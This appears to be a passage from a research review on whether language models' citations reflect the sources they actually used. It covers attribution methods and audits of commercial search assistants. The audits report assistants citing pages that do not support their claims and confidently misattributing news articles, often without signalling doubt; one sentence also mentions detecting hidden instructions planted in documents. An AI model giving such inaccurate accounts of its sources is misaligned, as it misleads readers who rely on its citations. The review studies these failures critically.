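### What the model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in the model's probabilities. They compared how certain the model was of the disputed value with and without the passages. One measure of uncertainty is entropy,

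H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. H is near zero when the model gives one token almost all the probability, and higher when it spreads the probability widely.

If the model has already memorized that the bridge in our imaginary town opened in 1931, H is low without the passages, and adding them changes H little. If it hasn't, H starts high and falls sharply once a passage supplies the year. A small fall therefore suggests that the answer may have come from memory.

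This kind of comparison scored 0.79 on average, on the same scale as the entailment checkers. Measurements taken only with the passages present were mostly no better than chance, because the model is confident in both kinds of answer once it has the passages.

But a model can take a fact from the passage even when it could have recalled it from memory. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value for 220 of the claims. When the researchers changed the passages, it answered from memory for only 29 of these and followed the passages for the other 191. Of the 205 claims whose value it could not produce without passages, 6 counted as coming from memory. The detector mainly identifies facts the model can recall. Being able to recall a fact makes use of memory more likely but doesn't establish it. When the researchers looked only at claims whose value the model could recall, the score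 fell to 0.65.

The detector is also not accurate enough for warning readers. If missing an answer from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging answers helps only when the share of correct flags is above 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be correct, but the highest share for any of the six models was 45%.

Methods that remove passages can also fail to detect answers from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the passages, records how the probability of the answer changes, and fits a simple formula that weights each sentence by how much the answer depends on it. In one example it needed only 32 trials for 98 sentences. But when Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to look for answers from memory, it scored 0.51, about the same as chance. They suggest that removing a passage, unlike changing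 a value in it, doesn't force the model to choose between two answers.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined how these scores change when a model learns the facts in its passages. They ranked passages by importance, trained the model on documents containing some of the same information, and ranked the passages again. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where 1 means identical.

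Trinh and colleagues count this drop as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable if the score is meant to help readers find evidence. But if the score is meant to show what the answer depends on, a drop may be correct, since a model that has learned a fact needs the passage less.

### Looking inside the model

Activation patching intervenes in the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers run the model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, then repeat one run with a few of its activations replaced by those from the other. If the behaviour changes, the replaced activations affect it.

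van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run the model also receives a document saying that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and in the other it receives an unrelated fact. The prompt tells it to cite the document only if it used it. After writing "Kampala", the model can either open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a full stop.

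The researchers measured the model's preference by subtracting its score for the full stop from its score for the bracket. For each patch they calculated

(patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the preference in that run. Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises the second figure to +2, it has restored 6/8, or 75%, of the difference.

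Changing the activations at one location, the word "Uganda" in the question, was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. The researchers infer that an early layer marks the name when it appears in the document, and that the model carries the mark over to the same name in the question. Activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

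Scaling the output of the relevant components also changed how often the model cited, with little effect on its answers. Multiplying the output by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. No single component controlled citing. Disrupting one component removed over 60% of the behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

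This is good evidence that name matching affects citations, but it doesn't show that the citations were unfaithful. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, and "Kampala" may have come from the document. Their irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so matching names was usually enough to tell a useful document from a useless one. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

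An earlier experiment on answers included examples of this kind. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, asked a retrieval model called ATLAS for the capital of Sweden and gave it various false or unhelpful contexts:

| What the context said about Milan | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
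| It has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| It has been well known since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| It became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

ATLAS copied "Milan" from the second sentence, even though that sentence doesn't say Milan is the capital. Without the word "Sweden", the model answered Stockholm again. In this example, a matching name seems to have influenced the answer itself.

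Farahani and Johansson found that ATLAS generally relied more on the context than on its memory, even for questions it could answer unaided. Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also found a strong bias towards retrieved text and very little use of memory. Abbas and colleagues found that 84% to 99% of the answers they could classify followed the edited passages. These models seem to rarely answer from memory, at least for short facts stated in the passages.

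### Which models and questions the tests cover

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Command R+ is much larger, but none of the studies tested a leading commercial model from 2026. The rise among the Qwen models suggests that larger models might rely on memory more, since they know more. They may also be better at noticing, and telling the user, when a passage conflicts with what they know.

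Outside researchers could run some of these tests on commercial models. Planting and substitution require only that they control the passages and can read the answer, though they usually can't control the passages in a search assistant that fetches live pages. Activation patching requires access to the model's internals, and the entropy method requires its token probabilities.

The tests also cover a narrow range of questions. Substitution works only when the same number appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of ASQA answers had such a number, but only 16.5% of the longer explanations in the ELI5 set did. Of the 89 ELI5 answers that the test could classify, only 4 came from memory, too few for a reliable rate. Changing one figure shows where that figure came from but gives little evidence about the rest of the reasoning. A legal argument or a medical recommendation may combine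 several documents with general knowledge, and it is unclear what substitution would mean there.

### Readers who can check and readers who can't

One objection to this work is that a reader who confirms a claim in a reliable source, as with Roosevelt's date of birth, doesn't need to know whether the model used that source. Worledge and colleagues similarly list only corroborative attribution as necessary for question answering. They stress that readers still need to look at the sources, because a system that searches the internet may cite unreliable ones.

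The objection is largely right for readers who check citations. The citations that moved in the planting tests pointed to passages that didn't support the claim. A careful reader would notice that a page about Nixon's speech doesn't mention *Rocky*. Khan and Bhuyan worry that someone could open the cartoon summary, find Heath Ledger's name and be satisfied, but that reader would have looked only for matching words.

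Van Dort and Heuss reply that many people can't check an answer against its source. Someone without medical training may be unable to tell whether a paper on drug interactions supports what an assistant says about it. The people who rely most on AI for specialised information may also be the least able to check it, and they may trust an answer because it cites a respected journal. Wallat and colleagues argue that such readers could judge an answer by the reputation of its source if systems could guarantee that the answer came from the cited document.

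Such a guarantee would have to cover whether the document supports the answer as well as whether the model used it. The model that dated the iPhone to 1967 used its passages and reported them accurately, but the passages were wrong. ATLAS used the sentence about Milan and Sweden but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it. A reader who can't judge the document would need to know that the source is reliable, that it supports the claim and that the answer depended on it.

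None of these methods can yet provide that guarantee for an individual answer. The planting and substitution tests estimate how often something goes wrong across hundreds of questions, and the detector gives too many false alarms. A patient reading about drug interactions would be better off having a pharmacist check whether the cited paper supports the advice.

Whether a model used a document matters more to people who have to correct or reuse its output. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who asks a model to draft a rental contract. Local law may support every clause, but the lawyer may still want to know whether the model borrowed wording from contracts written for another state. Similarly, a developer who finds a wrong answer needs to know whether to correct a document or look for the error in the model.

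## Systems built to tie an answer to its source

Several research groups have tried to build systems that link each answer to its evidence. Some systems search for sources after writing an answer, some cite passages as they write, and others select passages first and write from them.

### Finding evidence after the answer

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that adds sources to text another model has already written. It works in five steps:

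1. A language model, Google's PaLM, writes search questions about the claims in the text.
2. For each question, the system takes five web pages from Google Search and keeps the most relevant extract of four sentences.
3. PaLM decides whether the extract and the text give the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the text to match the extract, changing as little as possible.
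5. The system attaches up to five extracts as evidence.

One example in PaLM's instructions is a text that says a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. An article gives the average as two hours, so the edit changes only the number.

An editing system could make any text fully supported by replacing that text with the page it found. Gao and colleagues therefore asked people to judge both what share of sentences the extracts fully supported and whether the edited passage kept the original's intent.

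| Original text | Support before editing | Support after editing | Passages that kept their intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to Natural Questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| PaLM's reasoning about yes-or-no questions | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Replies in a conversation by LaMDA, another Google model | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

An earlier editing system reached 48.3% support on the Natural Questions answers but kept the intent of only 16% of them, and it often cut a passage down to one sentence. RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, so more than half the sentences still lacked full support after editing. Some of those sentences needed no source, but others were invented.

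The search comes after the original text is written, so the extracts affect the answer only where PaLM edits it. An unedited sentence with a supporting extract was still written from memory and matched to a source afterwards, although here the design makes that order clear.

Edits can also introduce errors. One text correctly gave NBC as the broadcaster of the series *In the Heat of the Night*. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the broadcaster to MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left in the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

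The wording of the search also affects which evidence it finds. When the researchers searched with a sentence claiming that California grows the most peaches, they found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article naming South Carolina. Gao and colleagues avoid calling their method fact-checking, because a source that supports a claim may itself be wrong. Newer work, such as *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), still compares its results with RARR's.

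### Citing while writing

ALCE, a prompting method from 2023, works like the systems in the planting and substitution experiments. The model has several documents in its context and cites them by number as it writes, but nothing guarantees that it used them.

Checking these citations can take a lot of reading. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) ran ALCE with Google's Gemini model on questions that call for long answers. The citations pointed to whole documents and averaged 2,153 tokens of cited text per sentence of the answer. About 27% of the sentences had no citation.

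### Selecting evidence before writing

Slobodkin and colleagues' own design reverses the order. The model first copies the relevant passages from the documents, some of them shorter than a sentence. It then sorts them into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write. Finally, it writes each sentence from its group, taking into account the sentences it has already written. The passages in a group become the citation for that sentence.

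People compared the results with ALCE's on long answers and on summaries of several documents. The version they assessed selects the passages first, then plans and writes in a single step.

| | ALCE | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Answers: cited text per sentence | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens |
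| Summaries: sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Summaries: cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 75 tokens |

The shorter citations saved readers time in both tasks, but support improved only for answers. Human raters scored support for the new system's answers 7 points higher than for ALCE's, while the gap was about 40 points (89.3 versus 49.8) when an entailment model did the scoring.

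Selecting passages first doesn't guarantee that the model relies on them when it writes a summary. Of 109 summary sentences that lacked full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in the one next to it. The model had evidently used text outside its selection, which it could do because the design highlights the selected passages within the documents and leaves the surrounding text visible. Some of the HotpotQA systems described earlier are stricter and hide the rejected text, though their selectors can still pick passages to fit an answer.

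### Quotations that software can check

Because the model copies its passages word for word, a program can search the documents for them. Slobodkin and colleagues discard any passage the program can't find. In another version, they restrict the model's choice of tokens while it copies, so it can only produce text that is in the documents.

This guarantees that the quoted words exist, but not that they are relevant or true. The invitation to watch a series on MeTV is a real quotation, but it doesn't identify the channel that first broadcast the show. A program would also find the misprint that gives the bridge's opening year as "1913". A quotation can even reverse its source's meaning. The words "the bridge opened in 1931" might come from a sentence that begins "Old guidebooks wrongly claim that".

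The check also covers only the words inside the quotation. Answers in the SEMQA dataset, for example, join copied facts with free text. A model writing this way could link two real quotations with a "because" that neither source supports. It could also choose a quotation to fit an answer it already had from memory, so verifying the quotation doesn't prove that the model got its answer from the source.

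### Measuring which passages mattered

ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that removes random sets of sentences from the documents, tries to measure use directly. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in and 0 if it is removed, and let f be the probability that the model gives its original response. ContextCite fits the formula

log(f/(1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sentences. The weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i. A weight of 3, for example, means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e³, or about 20. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. That is why 32 trials can be enough, though they still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the response.

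In one test, a Llama model named Steven Wilson as an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Of the two highest-scoring passages, one was about the album's release and the other was about his work with the band. Both facts are needed to answer the question.

A passage can influence a response without supporting it, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to test whether answers were accurate. They gave a model the passages that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this check predicted which answers were right better than the same check with the whole context. Their method of measuring influence also helps find hidden instructions planted in a document to control the response, which received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

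Like the removal tests described earlier, ContextCite can fail when several sentences give the same fact. It can also miss indirect use of a source. In the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the year of birth comes from the document, but the model can work out the age from its own previous sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for the age. As the substitution tests showed, removing passages also does little to show whether an answer came from memory or from the documents.

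### Rewarding citations that matter

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used the same idea to improve a model's citations. Let r be a statement in the response, C the whole context and E the sentences it cites. The reward is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the two scores defined earlier, with log probabilities in place of probabilities. It is high when the model is likely to write r from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to write it without them:

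reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

For each statement, the system generates ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones.

In the bridge example from the discussion of sufficiency, passages A and B both give the year as 1931, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 with both passages and 0.94 with either one alone. If it cites only A, the reward is log(0.94/0.94) = 0, because B can replace A. If it cites both and would give 1931 a probability of 0.05 without them, the reward is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. But if the model learned the date in training and gives it a probability of 0.90 without either passage, the reward for citing both is only log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. The reward is therefore a weak signal for facts the model learned in training,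 which are the ones it is most likely to answer without using the passages.

On a test with long documents, an 8-billion-parameter model's citations scored 73.8 before any changes, 77.5 when the system chose the best of ten, 77.9 after training, and 79.1 with both. Anthropic's citation service, running on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.3. The smaller model's training included a correction for length to stop it from simply citing more. Without that correction, its citations on HotpotQA grew by about 45% and the share that were relevant fell from 82.3% to 62.9%.

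GPT-4o judged whether each citation supported its statement, so these scores measure support. Chuang and colleagues intend citations to show what the model used, and they base their reward on that, but the scores don't measure whether the citations do show it. Choosing the best of ten citations also leaves the statement unchanged, so it can't make the model rely more on the documents.

### Making a model follow the retrieved text

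*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tries to change the answer instead of the citation. It starts from the finding that a model's activations differ between statements that agree with what the model has learned and statements that conflict with it. Its system, ProbeRAG, uses GPT-4o to break the retrieved text into single facts and keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier, called a probe, then uses the model's activations for each fact to predict whether the fact conflicts with what the model has learned.

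ProbeRAG marks the conflicting facts and trains the model to pay more attention to them. The training loss is

(1 − λ) × usual loss + λ × average of (1 − α)

where α is the attention weight that a later token gives to a token in a conflicting fact. Values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3 worked best. Above that, attention kept rising but accuracy fell.

These are exact-match scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

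| Test | Ordinary retrieval | ProbeRAG |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, single-step questions | 49.0 | 91.7 |
| FaithEval | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| SQuAD with conflicting facts | 46.0 | 53.3 |

The largest gain was on ConFiQA, which also supplied the training questions, so the other two tests are a better guide to performance on new material. The probe seems to contribute, since replacing it with one that guessed at random lowered the F1 score on FaithEval from 74.4 to 60.3.

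The tests mostly use passages with altered facts and count the altered answer as correct. They show that the model follows its documents more closely, not that its answers are more often true. A model trained this way would be more likely to answer 1913 if it retrieved the misprint about the bridge, even if it had learned the right year. Following the documents more closely is useful when they are more reliable than the model's memory, as with a company's current price list.

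### Matching closed-book answers to training text

Some researchers have tried to find sources for closed-book answers in the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance with BM25.

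The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. It is fast because the index lists every starting point in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. A user could open a training document containing the same words, follow its link to the original web page, and judge whether to trust that page.

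The developers warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the response or as evidence for it. To show that a document caused an answer, researchers would need to show that the model would have answered differently without it. Suppose ten documents contain the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931". Removing one and retraining the model would probably not change its answer, even if the ten together taught it the date. The model might also have learned the date from a page that says "the mayor cut the ribbon in 1931", which a search for matching words would miss. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the most influential training passages often didn't contain the relevant fact.

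*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. Renaming variables leaves only short matches with the source, which many other documents share, so OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer pieces of code.

A match may also cover only the wording around an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching tokens in the reasoning and about 1% in the decision, though decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning.

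*TRAK* (2023) treats finding the training text that caused an answer as a separate task, called fact tracing. Its benchmark trains a model further on a set of abstracts and uses only facts that the model gets right after this training but not before. This ensures that the abstracts made a difference, whereas matching words between an answer and a document can't. But methods that estimate each document's influence need far more computation than a text search, and according to *OLMoTrace* they are impractical for trillions of tokens.

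### Teaching a model to name its source

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put a label for each document into the training text so that the model could learn each fact along with its source. They created 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document. Each label combined the first three letters of the surnames in its document, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

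The researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and give the label of the source document. On questions about the other half, it answered 88.8% correctly. When its answer was right, its first choice of label was right 47.3% of the time, so it gave both the right answer and the right document for about 42% of these questions. The software allowed only existing labels, so the model could name the wrong document but not invent one.

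The surnames helped the model, but it didn't simply copy them. When two questions concerned people with the same surname, its ten most likely labels for each hardly overlapped. With random eight-digit labels, it still chose the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

The position of the label made a big difference. Putting it once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, because the model seemed to link it to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A method with less overhead was to put the label at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before giving the label.

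Since each fact was in only one document, the right label identified both a source that supported the answer and the document the model had learned it from. On the real web, many pages state the same fact, so a model might name a page that supports its answer but had little to do with how it learned the fact. Khalifa and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and suggest labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia.

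### Searching the model's own training data

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched a model's training data to decide whether it should answer a question. They used Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training data, and questions from TriviaQA. They counted a question as answerable if they could find a training document with enough information to answer it. A language model made these judgements and agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time.

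One system retrieves ten training documents for each question, and a classifier checks whether any of them is sufficient to answer it. If none is, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, the model answers with the first sufficient document in its context.

The main score, F1, combines the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of answerable questions it got right. The new system scored 58.6, compared with 40.1 for the best method that relied on memory alone. About 63% of its answers were right, up from 39%. It also declined to answer 87.6% of a separate set of unanswerable questions.

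Retrieval alone raised the untrained model's score from 30.8 to 40.0, and adding the classifier raised it to 46.6. Training the model to answer from a document raised the score with the classifier to 58.6. Without the classifier, the trained model scored only 19.7, because its training had always included a relevant document and it treated any document it received as relevant.

About 95% of the test questions were answerable, so the main score mostly reflects better answers rather than better judgement about when to abstain. The definition of what a model knows is also broad, because a model may not have retained a fact that was in its training data, as BART's failures showed.

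Kusuma and colleagues also gave the model a suitable document instead of retrieving one by search. It scored 68.3 with documents from its own training data and 60.6 with documents from TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that text the model has seen before is easier for it to use. But they had chosen the training documents because a language model judged them sufficient to answer the questions, while TriviaQA's makers didn't confirm that every document answers its question. The model may therefore have scored higher with the training documents because they were better evidence.

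The system is no longer closed-book, because the model is given a document. A reader can check that document, but it may not be where the model first learned the fact, and the experiment didn't test whether the model used the document to answer.

### What each design guarantees

| Design | Can the reader check the source? | Does the source support the answer? | Did the model use the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
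| RARR | Yes, short extracts | Not guaranteed; 28–43% of sentences in tests | Only where it edited the text |
| Citing while writing (ALCE) | Yes, but whole documents | Not guaranteed; 88–89% of sentences in tests | Possibly; not guaranteed |
| Attribute First, then Generate | Yes, short passages | Not guaranteed; 80–94% of sentences in tests | Likely, but it could also use other text |
| Verified quotation | Yes, exact words | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
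| ContextCite | Yes, individual sentences | Not guaranteed | Estimated; unreliable for repeated or remembered facts |
| SelfCite | Yes, individual sentences | More often than before training | Rewarded, but not tested |
| ProbeRAG | Only if the system shows its passages | Answers match the text more often | More likely; not guaranteed |
| OLMoTrace | Yes, if the training data are public | Not guaranteed | Not shown |
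| Source-aware training | Yes, if the label leads to a document | For 47% of correct answers in the test | Yes for correct labels in the test, where each fact had one source |
| Retrieving training data (Kusuma and colleagues) | Yes, if the training data are public | A classifier checks, but can be wrong | Not tested |

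## Audits of search assistants in use

Outside researchers usually can't see or change how a commercial search assistant chooses its sources, but they can ask it questions and check its answers and citations by hand. These audits test the whole product, including its search engine and language model, and measure how often its citations fail in practice.

### Citation recall and citation precision

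Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four products that wrote answers with numbered citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. In early 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each, including old Google searches, new questions from the forum Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Annotators then compared the answers with the cited pages, using two measures:

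- citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ sentences that make a claim about the world
- citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about the bridge in our imaginary town. The first gives the opening year and cites pages 1 and 2, the second gives the length and cites page 3, and the third says, without a citation, that workers repainted the bridge in 1990. Pages 1 and 2 both confirm the year, but page 3 doesn't mention the length. One of the three sentences is fully supported, so citation recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 67%. An assistant could raise its recall by citing hundreds of pages after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply.

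A citation that supports only part of a sentence normally counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues make an exception when several cited pages together support the whole sentence but none does alone. For example, if a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and cites one page for each, both citations count. They also expect a citation for every claim about the world, even obvious ones, and give "The Pope is Catholic" as an example.

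On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the four products' sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they followed (citation precision).

Citation precision fell as people's ratings of helpfulness rose, with a correlation of −0.96, though this figure may be based on only four data points, one for each product. Liu and colleagues suggest that some products copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but left irrelevant material in the answers.

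Neither measure shows whether a product took a sentence from the page it cited. Liu told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that it was unclear how often these models relied on what they had retrieved rather than on their own knowledge.

### Finding the original news article

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports tests that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, ran in February 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in all. An ordinary Google search for the same extracts returned the original article among the first three results.

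The auditors marked each response on whether it gave the right article, publisher and web address, and used a separate label for responses that gave no information. Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%.

Few of the tools reported when they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but only 15 of its responses indicated any doubt, and it never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more queries right than the free versions but also more wrong, mostly because they declined less often. Closed-book benchmarks show the same trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

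Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had a link that led to an error page, which would be obvious to a reader. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 extracts to the wrong source, which is easier to miss because a reader who recognised the publisher's name might not look further.

These error rates are a poor guide to how the tools handle everyday questions, because few people ask a chatbot to identify an extract. Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The researchers therefore didn't expect every answer to be right, but expected the tools to indicate when they couldn't find an article. They ran each query only once, and a second run would probably have given different answers.

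### Answers to news questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested a more ordinary use, answering questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences.

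Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact or added opinions of their own. A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, a missing source, or a statement about a source that nobody could verify. These are the shares of responses with significant problems, as EBU reports them:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
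|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raised the average problem rates a lot. Without it, about 34% of responses had a significant problem of any kind, and about 18% had a significant sourcing problem. Across all four assistants, significant sourcing problems were more common than significant accuracy problems, which affected 20% of responses.

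In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini based part of its answer on a satirical radio segment, which it presented as serious reporting. Its link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

Problems other than sourcing were most common on stories that were changing quickly or needed careful attribution. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters had added.

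Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than for an ordinary question. The journalists also worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU is campaigning for more control over that use. Other raters might have been more lenient about what counts as significant.

### Where later news errors came from

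A newer set of assistants did much better on short factual questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with their own web search on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. They used 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six languages.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with at least one citation |
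|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

A model's citation rate was a poor indicator of its accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro but made more than twice as many errors.

The answer options made the test easier. On another day's questions, the models averaged 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without them. The version without options is closer to how people use chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 may not mean much.

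Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the causes of the 1,497 errors. The assistant had failed to find relevant material in 38.8% of cases, had found a related source with different details in 32.7%, and had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3%. These shares are approximate because all three classifiers agreed on just over half of the errors, but they fit the earlier finding that retrieval success matters more than the choice of model.

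Accuracy on Hindi questions averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but models used English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. The test used the BBC article as its reference, so it counted this as an error. A reader who opened the English source would have found support for the answer, and the two figures may have covered different periods or groups.

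An assistant's list of sources also depends on which sites it may use. When asked questions that all came from BBC articles, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and Suzgun and colleagues think much of the variation comes from differences in how companies respond to such restrictions. Readers can't assume that the page an assistant cites is the best one available.

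When the researchers put a false detail into the question, the same models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model that was best at spotting false details caught 80% of them but ranked second in accuracy, behind one that caught only 59%, so noticing a mistake in the question and finding the right answer seem to be partly separate skills.

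### Medical references

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source in a health answer: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. For example, a trial in adults might support a claim about a drug's dose but be a poor guide for a child.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 project by Wu and colleagues, examined whether the sources that models cited supported the models' medical statements. It found that working links did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved the pages. According to Suzgun and colleagues' summary of the results, 30% to 50% of individual statements may lack adequate support.

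The results of another medical study look more favourable. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* checked 3,250 references GPT-4 supplied. Of these, 383 were invented, and 95.8% of the real ones supported the text, so about 84% of all the references were both real and supportive.

The two results measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The GPT-4 study counted references, as citation precision does, while the SourceCheckup figure counts statements, as citation recall does. An answer could have five good references and still contain many statements that none of them supports. The studies also used different models and medical questions.

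### Answering from search snippets

A search engine shows a short extract, called a snippet, with each result. A search assistant can answer from the snippets or open the pages first. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examines how often models answer from the snippets alone and what errors result.

The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. The facts included athletes' clubs, company revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels. Each had an old and a current value, so the researchers could recognise outdated answers.

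They first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. In one test on 8 August 2026, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced him as CEO on 1 March.

Luna was right on 93.5% of the open questions it answered, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, it was right on only 23.3%. Yet it opened no page in 53.6% of all episodes, which also included tasks such as checking a claim or finding the outdated fact in a list.

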